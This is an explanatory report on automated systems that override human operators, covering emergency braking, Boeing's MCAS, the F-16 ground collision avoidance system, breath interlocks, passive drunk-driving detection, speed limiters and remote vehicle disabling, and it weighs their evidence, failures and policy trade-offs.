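The largest study comes from a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) explains that the researchers matched carmakers' equipment records with police crash reports. The data covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. WardsAuto reports that the analysis included about 2.1 million crashes and that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49%.

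The systems have also improved. MITRE's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found a reduction of 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for models from 2021 to 2023. For frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 9%.

Earlier IIHS estimates, which NHTSA cites in the 2024 rule, were reductions of 50% in rear-end crashes and 25% to 27% in pedestrian crashes. The rear-end figure is close to MITRE's, but the pedestrian figures are not. This may be partly because MITRE also counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom a system designed to detect pedestrians may miss. By both sets of estimates, AEB has so far reduced rear-end crashes much more than crashes with people outside the car.

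None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. People who buy cars with AEB may drive more carefully than others, and their cars may be safer in other ways, though researchers can adjust for some of these differences. The study also did not establish whether the brakes activated in a given crash, which would require data from the car. A false activation without a crash produces no police report, so the study cannot show how often cars brake unnecessarily.

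### Unexpected braking

In its November 2026 proposal, NHTSA asks the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it still lacks a good measure of either. The French representative at the United Nations working party also organised a workshop on the subject in January 2026, and the working party planned to discuss AEB reliability later that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026).

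In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 for unexpected braking by a system other than AEB. Drivers had reported that their cars suddenly slowed on fast roads with nothing ahead, which became known as "phantom braking". This happened only with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation, calls the alleged defect "separate and distinct" from AEB, which sounds and displays a warning when it intervenes. The case therefore shows what can happen when a car brakes at speed for no visible reason, but not how often AEB activates falsely.

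Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. At the midpoint of those ranges, the car brakes at more than a third of its full capacity. Many incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Shadows could explain this, since they can mislead a camera but do not reflect radar. However, the document does not establish a cause.

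Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably caused some of the decline, but complaints had also risen with publicity, so part of it may reflect fading attention.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. It had found no crashes or injuries. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and drivers had typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

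The hazard was low partly because the counter-override worked, and FMVSS 127 does not require one for AEB. It was probably also low because following drivers kept their distance. AEB can brake much harder than these cars typically did, so the absence of crashes here is only weak evidence that false AEB activations are safe.

The investigation also shows how few complaints may reach a regulator. NHTSA received 1,182 reports directly, less than 5% of the 25,731 that Tesla had. The hundreds of AEB reports in France may likewise be a small fraction of the total.

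## Aircraft that overrule their pilots

Tesla drivers could end the unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. When an airliner's nose drops for no good reason, pilots similarly react by pulling back on the control column. On a Boeing 737, this normally also cuts off any electric nose-down command. On the 737 MAX, Boeing disabled that cut-off for one system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which played a central part in two crashes.

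### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in tight turns and close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep lifting properly. A light column makes it easy to pull too far. MCAS made the pilot pull harder by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended downwards. It acted only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high.

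KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, adds that Boeing needed MCAS for a commercial reason, to make the MAX handle enough like older 737s that their pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6° in one activation. Flight tests then showed that MCAS needed to move it further at low speeds, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. The stabiliser can move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the stop. At 0.27° a second, a full activation took about nine seconds.

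The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Whether that was acceptable depended on how dangerous a mistaken activation would be. Boeing rated it a "major" failure, which may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for the next most severe class, "hazardous", is once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the MAX's sensors had failed about once in a million hours, so a single sensor was reliable enough for a major failure but ten times too unreliable for a hazardous one. That estimate rests on one failure, but the wider 737 fleet had 25 false stall warnings in 240 million hours, mostly from faulty sensors, which is right at the limit for a hazardous failure.

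The rating in turn depended on how pilots would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would react within three seconds, pull back, and then use the electric trim switches on the control wheel to return the stabiliser to its proper position. KNKT found that the simulator tests behind the rating never included a full 2.5° stabiliser movement or the false warnings that a faulty sensor triggers at the same time. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each one.

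MCAS was likely to activate repeatedly because it reset each time the pilot released the trim switch after a correction. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Pilots did not know about MCAS because in 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of their manual and the training on differences from older 737s, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself. The FAA had not examined the system closely. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports the US inspector general's finding that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system, so the agency concentrated on other parts of the aircraft. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the higher limit but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment.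 KNKT thinks the agency's flight-control specialists may never have learned of the new limit.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21° too high. On the flight to Jakarta that night, the stall warning shook the captain's column from take-off until landing, and the aircraft kept trimming its nose down. After 12 of these nose-down movements in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain switched off the electric trim with the two cutout switches. When the captain later switched it back on, the movements returned, and the crew flew the rest of the way turning the trim wheel by hand. In the maintenance log, the captain noted disagreeing speeds and altitudes but did not mention the stall warning or the cutout switches.

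Another crew took the same aircraft out the next morning as flight 610. For just over five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times and the captain trimmed it back up. Meanwhile, the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which would not have stopped MCAS. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed for only one to four seconds at a time, and the stabiliser moved further with each activation. By the end, he was pulling with 103 pounds (47 kg) of force, above the certification limit of 75 pounds. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover, killing all 189 people on board.

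According to KNKT, the crew could have countered MCAS by trimming long enough to undo each activation fully, by using the cutout switches, or by no longer touching the trim switches, since releasing them reset MCAS. Nobody would guess the third option without knowing how MCAS worked.

The FAA concluded from the Denpasar flight that an average crew could work out the problem with existing procedures. That is a generous reading of one success, because the crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed the aircraft diving, and a captain who knew that the sensor was new. KNKT points out that the fault did not look like the runaway stabiliser pilots train for, which moves continuously. MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it, and the stall warning may have drowned out the trim wheel turning.

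On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered Boeing 737 MAX crews to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser moved without their command. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, and its left angle-of-attack sensor soon read 74.5° while the right one read 15.3°. MCAS, an automatic trim system, pushed the nose down. The crew followed the procedure and used the cutout switches, but then could not trim by hand. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

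Ethiopia's final report blames the crash on repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, disputes parts of the report. It thinks a bird probably knocked off the sensor's vane, and it calls the finding that pilots lacked documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months earlier. If the NTSB is right about the documentation, the design looks worse in one respect, because the crew had information that Lion Air's pilots lacked, carried out the step that was supposed to stop MCAS, and still could not recover. Air loads on the tail make the trim wheel harder to turn at high speed, and the FAA later added a note to the checklist that slowing down makes it easier.

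### An authorised override that failed the other questions

Boeing was entitled to install MCAS. The regulations required more resistance in the control column, Boeing chose a lawful way to provide it, and the FAA certified the system. This answers only the first of the five questions for judging an override.

MCAS failed on disclosure because the pilots whose commands it countered did not know it existed. It failed on evidence because one faulty sensor could trigger it even while a working sensor on the other side of the nose gave a different reading. It also failed on proportion because it was meant to make the column feel heavier, but could move the stabiliser until the pilots were no longer strong enough to hold the nose up.

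MCAS has a mixed record on cancellation and inspection. Pilots could cancel it, but pulling back on the control column did not work, the trim switches stopped it for only five seconds at a time, and the cutout switches left them with a manual trim wheel they might not be able to turn. Inspection went better, since investigators found the pattern of repeated nose-down commands in the flight recorder data within a week of the first crash. The recorder had also stored that pattern on the earlier flight from Denpasar, but nothing in the captain's report prompted anyone to check.

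The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return on 18 November 2020. Its review matches each fault with a change:

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor | It compares both, and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time |
| It could act again after each trim input | It acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and resets only when the angle has fallen |
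| Repeated movements could overpower the column | A limit on total movement lets pilots hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
| Crews had trouble recognising the fault and responding | Eight new or revised procedures, and special training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only with an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | Each flight control computer checks the other and can block its commands |
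| Nobody noticed that the Lion Air sensor was miscalibrated | An independent check after sensor repairs, and a test of both sensors before each aircraft's return to service |

The 5.5° threshold would have detected the sensor disagreement in both accidents, where the readings differed by 21° and 59°. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the only safe response is to shut MCAS down. This is tolerable because the aircraft needs MCAS only in manoeuvres that airliners rarely make. However, if the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS keeps running on the other sensor alone. A second failure on the same flight could then activate MCAS falsely, but only once.

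Pulling back on the column still does not cut off MCAS, because the system exists to act while a pilot is pulling back. This makes the limit on total movement more important, since with it the pilot can now always pull hard enough to overcome MCAS.

### A system that waits until the last moment

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) overrules pilots far more completely than MCAS did. It takes over the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

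The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights. Auto GCAS continually uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to calculate the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The system does nothing as long as this path clears the ground by a set margin. Once the path touches the margin, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The system's designers followed three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Doing no harm comes first because a system that acts on bad data can crash a healthy aircraft, so it should stay off when its data may be unreliable. Not impeding the pilot comes second because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose. They would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and would then have no protection from it.

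A rough calculation shows what waiting achieves. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive follows an arc of radius *v*²/*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* the acceleration that bends its path. In a dive at angle *θ*, the height it loses while pulling out is

(*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos *θ*)

Suppose an F-16 dives at 30° and 250 m/s with its wings level. Auto GCAS pulls about 5 g, of which roughly 1 g offsets gravity, so the net acceleration is about 39 m/s² and the aircraft loses about 210 metres before levelling off. A pilot pulling 9 g, the most the F-16 allows, would lose about 105 metres. The aircraft descends 125 metres a second, so the system acts less than a second before it would be too late for a pilot to recover even at 9 g. If it acted five seconds earlier, pilots could not continue this dive below about 840 metres.

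The F-16's automatic manoeuvre is nearly the best one available, so by the time the system acts, the pilot has almost no useful alternative. Emergency braking at motorway speeds has to act earlier, while the driver still has a choice, because a driver can still swerve after it is too late to brake.

The pilot can still cancel the recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick. Defence Blog describes the system as protecting pilots who are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. It works without any action from them, and cancelling it takes a deliberate act, so an unconscious pilot's failure to respond does not cancel it.

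In May 2016, a foreign trainee blacked out under high g-forces in an F-16, and the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled it upright, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

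These are strong cases because an aircraft that needed the recovery would probably have hit the ground without it. They do not show how often the system acts needlessly. Air Combat Command reports that the system flew 1,670 automatic recoveries in development tests without a failure. This result shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 560 recoveries would fail under the same conditions. It does not show how the system performs with a faulty map or a damaged sensor.

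### Limits that yield and limits that hold

In modern fly-by-wire airliners, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can modify them. The two largest manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus, limit those commands differently. On a Boeing 777, a pilot who banks beyond 35° feels the wheel push back, but can bank further by pushing harder. On an Airbus A330 in normal operation, the computers limit the bank to 67° and the load to 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. These approaches correspond to the soft and hard protection that Inagaki and Sheridan compared in cars.

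Firm limits help most when a pilot is frightened and has no time. Someone who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make, without having to judge how close it is to stalling or breaking. With a yielding limit, the same pilot might pull too hard and stall, or pull too gently and climb less steeply than the aircraft could.

The argument for letting pilots exceed an aircraft's built-in limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot about to hit a mountain might rather bend the wings than obey a limit meant to protect them. The sensors may also be wrong, in which case a limit the pilot cannot override blocks the pilot's commands to prevent a danger that does not exist.

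On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in its data. Two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to false angle-of-attack values and pitched the aircraft down, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report. The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reported that it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers were hurt. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

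Unlike MCAS, this aircraft's computers had three sources of data and a filter for bad values. When a sensor's reading jumped, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, it could get through, so the extra sensors did not protect against this flaw in the program that compared them. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* notes that the unit's manufacturer had not identified such spikes as a possible failure.

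Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators as saying this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. By comparison, the MAX had flown only about half a million hours when Lion Air 610 crashed. Airbus redesigned the program, though nobody established what had triggered the spikes.

The accident is weaker evidence against firm limits than it first appears, because a yielding limit would probably have prevented few of the injuries. Two seconds is hardly enough time for a pilot to notice a sudden dive, decide that it is a mistake and override the limit. The firm limit would have been far more dangerous if the false readings had persisted. An Airbus crew can remove the limits by switching off some of the units that feed data to the computers, but first they have to realise that the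 computers are wrong. They would have much less time to do so at 5,000 feet than at 37,000.

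## Breath interlocks, impairment detection and speed limiters

An ignition interlock is a breath tester wired into a car's ignition. The car will not start until the driver blows into it and passes. Unlike the limits built into an Airbus, which apply to every pilot, an interlock restricts one particular driver, usually because a court has convicted that person of drunk driving.

Most US states set the device to block the start above a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.02 grams per decilitre, according to the *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving. That is a quarter of the 0.08 limit for most other drivers. Because a driver could drink after starting the car, the device also requires samples at random times during the journey. If the driver fails one of these tests, the device records the failure but does not cut the engine, because losing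 power in traffic would be dangerous.

A breath interlock's sensor drifts with use, so a service centre has to recalibrate it periodically. CT Mirror reports that some drivers in Connecticut must take the device in every 25 to 30 days. If the driver misses the appointment, the device locks the car. Otherwise, a driver who had tampered with the device could avoid taking it in.

### Do interlocks work?

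MADD counted about 2.7 million starts that interlocks blocked in 2025 because the driver's blood alcohol level was 0.02 or higher. Only 337,000 of those starts were blocked at 0.08 or higher, so in 87% of cases the driver was under the ordinary limit. A court can reasonably hold a convicted drunk driver to a stricter limit, but the 2.7 million figure is a poor measure of how much drunk driving the devices prevent. Even the 337,000 figure probably includes repeated attempts by the same people in one evening, and some of them may have taken another car.

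Better evidence comes from comparing offenders with and without the device. MADD cites a meta-analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which found 67% fewer repeat offences with interlocks than with licence suspension alone. This is plausible because a suspended licence does not stop a car from starting. MADD also quotes an estimate that 75% of people with suspended licences keep driving.

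The comparison may overstate the interlock's effect, though. In 37 states, at least some offenders can get their licence back without using an interlock, by waiting until the order runs out. Those who accept one may be more willing to change than those who wait. The benefit also seems to depend on the device staying in the car, since MADD acknowledges that people can go back to driving drunk after it is removed. Some states therefore extend the order for drivers who keep failing the test.

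MADD also credits IIHS with finding that laws requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers reduce drunk-driving deaths by 26%. That is a large effect for a device fitted only to people the police have already caught. The prospect of an interlock may deter other drivers, or the states that pass such laws may be doing more against drunk driving in other ways. The evidence that interlocks stop their users from driving drunk is stronger than the evidence for any exact number of lives saved.

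### The Intoxalock outage

Intoxalock, a company in Iowa, serves about 150,000 interlock users in 46 states. On 14 March 2026 it suffered what it called a "cyber event" and paused some of its systems as a precaution. Its service centres could then no longer calibrate devices, so cars locked as their calibration dates passed, even if the drivers were sober.

Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* reports that an auto shop in Maine told a local television station its car park was full of cars that would not start for at least a week. A driver in Wisconsin complained online about missing work and having to pay for a tow.

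On 18 March, four days into the outage, Intoxalock began giving affected customers a ten-day extension through the service centres, which were hard to reach for anyone whose car was already locked. The company offered roadside assistance and promised to pay for towing and other direct costs, but not for the calibration. It restored its systems on the evening of 22 March, after eight days.

The states' role is less clear. Longform.social reports that an Oklahoma oversight board issued an advisory about a "nationwide outage" and that the company's relief excluded some states and some device models. State interlock rules differ and can limit what a company may do for its customers during an outage.

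Nobody has published a full account of the attack. Security Boulevard, citing the security firm UpGuard, reports that someone flooded Intoxalock's servers with traffic. But UpGuard's *Intoxalock Investigating Cyberattack* (2026) lists "unauthorized access" on 14 March, which is a different kind of attack because flooding a server does not require getting into it. Intoxalock said it had received no ransom demand and that no customer data had leaked.

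Some reports also overstated how many drivers were affected. Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage* says that roughly 150,000 drivers suddenly could not start their cars, but that is the total number of people who use the device. Intoxalock told Gadget Review that the devices themselves had kept working. The outage affected only customers whose devices needed calibration, either because it was due or because the device had locked for another reason, such as a failed breath test.

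The company estimated that 7–10% of its 6,000 customers in Connecticut had come due for calibration by 21 March, which is 420 to 600 people. The same share of all its customers would be 10,500 to 15,000. This may be too low, because if everyone needed calibration once a month, about a quarter would come due in a week. But some customers got their extension before their car locked. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) and Security Boulevard put the number of stranded drivers in the thousands, which seems about right.

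### A lock that could not tell an outage from evasion

Each device was already programmed to lock unless it was calibrated, so the unidentified attackers did not need to send any commands to the cars. When calibration became impossible, the devices locked for drivers the company had turned away, just as they would have for drivers who never showed up.

The fault therefore lay in designing the device to lock the car when calibration was overdue. Every locked car still had a working breath tester, so letting drivers who passed the test start their cars would have kept most of the protection against drunk driving. The readings might have been slightly less accurate, but the company's own extension allowed calibration up to ten days late, and the outage lasted only eight. If each device had applied that extension automatically, no driver would have been locked out merely because a calibration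 fell due during the outage.

An automatic extension would give dishonest drivers ten more days before anyone inspected the device. The device could limit this by allowing only one extension, recording it, and locking at once if it detected tampering. Drivers already locked out after a failed test would still have needed another way to unlock their cars, such as a code that a service centre could issue without the main servers.

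### Testing every driver

Courts order interlocks for individual drivers, but Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act would put a similar override in every new passenger car. Drunk-driving deaths are a strong reason for the requirement. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher, about 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*.

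The law requires NHTSA to write a safety standard for technology that does at least one of two things:

- It monitors how a person drives, accurately identifies whether the driver may be impaired, and if so prevents or limits the car's operation.
- It accurately detects whether the driver's BAC is at or above the legal limit, and if it is above, prevents or limits the car's operation.

Either way, the detection must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without any action by the people in the car. That rules out a conventional interlock, which requires the driver to blow into a tube.

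Congress required a final standard by November 2024 but allowed up to three more years if a standard could not yet meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 comments. It has not proposed a standard, and its February 2026 report gives no date for one.

NHTSA's main reason is that no carmaker yet sells a car with a passive sensor that can detect whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration is 0.08. Since 2008 the agency has worked with an industry group on sensors that read alcohol from ambient breath or through the skin of a finger, but they are still in development. Many cars already have driver-facing cameras, but most are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA also needs a repeatable test, so it has built a prototype that simulates a drunk person exhaling.

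The agency has not settled what the car should do after detecting a drunk driver either. Keeping the car from starting is simple enough, but if it detects the problem only on the motorway, stopping in its lane could cause the sort of crash the law is meant to prevent.

### How many sober people would be stuck

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even a detection system with 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually, counting both sober drivers blocked and drunk drivers missed. That estimate appears too low. Wrongly blocking one sober trip in 1,000 would stop about 227 million trips a year, or more than 600,000 a day. Someone who drives three times a day would be wrongly blocked about once a year.

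The CDC estimates that people drove drunk 127 million times in 2020. Even if the system caught every case, about 64% of the trips it blocked would have sober drivers. Automatic braking has the same problem with rare emergencies.

The system could still do more good than harm. NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths caused by drunk driving at about $165 billion a year. If every car had the system and it prevented all those deaths, dividing $165 billion by the number of sober trips blocked each year would give the break-even average cost per blocked trip.

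| Sober trips wrongly blocked | Number per year | Break-even cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | $73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | $730 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | $7,300 |

A wrongly blocked trip may delay someone by a few minutes or lose them a day's pay. By this measure, the system would probably be worth having if it made one error in 1,000, but it might well not be at one in 100. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come anywhere close to 99.9% accuracy.

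The averages also obscure differences between drivers and between trips. Errors would probably recur for the same drivers, such as those with a medical condition that affects their eyes or steering. A few blocked trips would do far more harm than the loss of a day's pay, for instance if the driver were fleeing a fire.

A second test would greatly help sober drivers whom the passive sensor flags by mistake. If the car refused to start only after a flagged driver failed a breath test, most sober drivers could clear themselves in under a minute. NHTSA would have to decide whether such a design still counts as passive. The statutory definition doesn't mention any way for the driver to override the system, and a "drive anyway" button would defeat the purpose, so a quick retest looks like the best remedy for a sober driver.

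### The "kill switch" label

The technology is defined as an on-board override, unlike the remote disabling that lenders and police use. The definition doesn't require a communication link or give anyone outside the car a way to send commands. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and the Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that the law would enable the government to disable cars remotely. The label is fair only in the narrower sense that the technology could prevent the car from being driven.

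The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. MADD (2026) correctly replies that the law does not authorise tracking, remote shutdown or the collection and sale of drivers' data, but a carmaker may not need this law's permission to store what a cabin camera records. Modern cars often have a data connection, and insurers, employers and the police would be interested in a record of failed alcohol tests. NHTSA has called privacy critical to the design of any system and lists it among the problems it still has to solve. A standard could answer most of the objection by requiring the car to process the readings internally and then delete them. A wrongly blocked driver would then have less evidence for a complaint, unless the driver could choose to save a copy.

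Opponents in Congress also object on due process grounds, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*. Interlock users have usually been before a court, whereas section 24220 would test millions of people who are not suspected of anything. If the sensor is accurate, supporters can reasonably answer that a car that won't start is not a criminal penalty and that drunk drivers mostly endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

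The House of Representatives has twice refused to cut off funding for the law, by 229 to 201 in November 2023 (The Federalist, 2023) and by 268 to 164 in January 2026. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to block implementation while still paying for research, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026). MADD objects that this would let regulators study the issue instead of requiring them to regulate.

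The committee's amendment is not law. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that Congress had not finished its annual spending bills and would probably extend existing funding. Section 24220 therefore still stands, but there is no standard to put it into effect. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, rejects social media claims that kill switches will arrive in 2027 models.

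### Speed limiters

Speed limiters are also split between devices for all drivers and devices for offenders. Since July 2024 the European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car. The system gets the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. If the driver goes faster, it may sound a warning, vibrate, push back against the accelerator pedal or reduce engine power. The driver can always exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch the system off until the car is next started.

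As with emergency braking, the reason to let the driver cancel the override is that the machine may be wrong. On a motorway, the car's camera can pick up a 50 km/h sign meant for the slip road, and its map can be out of date. A driver who can override such a mistake loses very little, but one held to 50 km/h among lorries doing 90 is in danger. A limiter that the driver can cancel is therefore the sensible choice for a device every driver must have, although it does little to stop someone determined to speed.

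Some US states have chosen firmer limiters for that kind of driver. A Virginia law passed in 2025 lets courts order one, starting in July 2026, for people convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph. A Washington State law from the same year takes effect in 2029. Like interlocks, these limiters are imposed after an offence and, unlike a licence suspension, let the offender keep driving.

The Hawaii State Legislature's bill *HB2023 SD1* (2026) defines an active system as an aftermarket device that prevents a car from exceeding the speed limit but "does not interact with the braking system". Presumably it would hold back the engine. The car could still gain speed downhill, and on entering a slower zone it would coast down to the new limit. This makes the limiter less strict, but it also prevents a misread sign from making the car brake hard in front of a lorry. The definition excludes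 zones where the limit changes from hour to hour, since a stored map would get those limits wrong.

The Hawaii definition also covers equipment for monitoring and data transmission, so a limiter of this kind could have the same problem as Intoxalock's devices. If it lost its map or its connection, it could hold the car to the last known limit, but that might be 25 mph for a driver joining a motorway. It would be safer to let the car run without a limit and record the outage. A court could then question a driver whose limiter kept failing.

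## Remote disabling of cars and buses

Some devices block a car's starter when someone elsewhere sends an order, unlike a breath interlock, which responds to a measurement taken in the car. The car usually cannot verify that the order is justified. The sender may be working with the police, collecting a debt or acting on a grudge.

### How a stop order reaches a car

To disable a car remotely, somebody presses a button in an app or on a web page. The company's server checks that the account is allowed to control the car, then sends the command over the mobile network to a modem in the car. In a recent model, the modem passes the command along the car's internal network to the computer that manages the engine. In an older car, the modem may be in a small box that the dealer fitted under the dashboard. The box opens a switch in the wire to the starter motor, so the engine doesn't start when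 the driver turns the key. An electric car has no starter motor, but its computer can keep the battery disconnected from the drive motor.

Remotely cutting a car's ignition or fuel pump can stop it while it is moving. The driver then loses power assistance for the steering and, after a few presses of the pedal, for the brakes, possibly in the fast lane of a motorway. Cutting the starter motor's wire can only prevent the engine from starting, because the starter does nothing once the engine is running.

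An order to disable a vehicle can arrive late. During a ten-second delay, a car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres, and a car with no signal may receive the order hours after it was sent. The server therefore cannot determine whether stopping will be safe when the order takes effect. If the order only blocks the next start, the delay does not endanger anyone already driving. Before an order slows a moving car, someone watching the car or a system inside it must check that slowing down is safe.

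Blocking a restart can still strand people, because engines stall and drivers switch them off at petrol stations. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019), a law review article on companies that remotely alter or deactivate their customers' devices, cites reports of people stuck in dangerous neighbourhoods and of parents who could not take a child to the emergency room.

### Stolen cars

General Motors sells a stolen-vehicle service through OnStar, its subscription for connected cars. According to GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*, the owner files a police report and then calls OnStar, which locates the car and tells only the police where it is. OnStar can block the next start and, once it has confirmation that the car is stolen, can also slow the car to a stop during a pursuit. GM Canada's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* specifies that OnStar does both at the direction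 of the police.

In October 2009 a man with a sawn-off shotgun took a Chevrolet Tahoe from its owner in Visalia, California. Police found the truck and it sped away, so OnStar disabled the accelerator pedal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OnStar stops truck that was carjacked at gunpoint* (2009). The owner knew OnStar could do this, and had persuaded a reluctant passenger to obey the gunman and let the truck go.

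TheBlaze (2012) reports that a thief drove a Camaro to Chicago, and that OnStar told the owner it could not act until a police car was behind the car. When the accelerator stopped working, the Camaro crashed into bushes, but the thief was unhurt. A driver who loses the accelerator can still steer and brake, but may not do so well while fleeing the police.

Remote disabling is easiest to defend when a car has been reported stolen. The owner has asked for it, the driver has no right to the car, and the alternative may be a high-speed chase. A relative in a quarrel over the car could file a false police report, but doing so is a crime and puts that person's name on record. Waiting for a police car before disabling the stolen one also helps prevent a crash, because the officers can see the traffic and the OnStar operator cannot.

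### Lenders

Lenders use starter interrupt devices mainly on cars they finance for people with poor credit. One such borrower, Erin Hayes in North Carolina, told The Pew Charitable Trusts (2018) that in 2013 she forgot a payment and found after work that her Kia would only beep. She had not known about the device. The lender let the car run for an hour so she could pay, and threatened to disable it again if she did not.

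Another driver, T. Candice Smith, testified to the Nevada legislature that her steering locked and her car shut off on Interstate 15, and that she barely reached the shoulder. A switch in the starter wire could not have done that. If the device was the cause, the installer had probably connected it to something else, such as the ignition.

Nevada and New Jersey passed laws on these devices in 2017. The table's sources are FindLaw for the Nevada statute and the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning motor vehicle payment assurance devices*.

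| | Nevada | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest the lender may block the car | 30 days after the due date of a missed payment | 5 days into default on a loan with weekly payments, otherwise 10 |
| Warning | 48 hours | 72 hours, through at least two channels |
| Car in use | The device may not turn off a running engine | The device may not disable a car while someone is operating it |
| Use after a block | At least two emergency starts per payment cycle, each giving 24 hours of driving | One start, giving at least 48 hours of driving |
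| Does a block count as repossession? | Yes | The act does not say |

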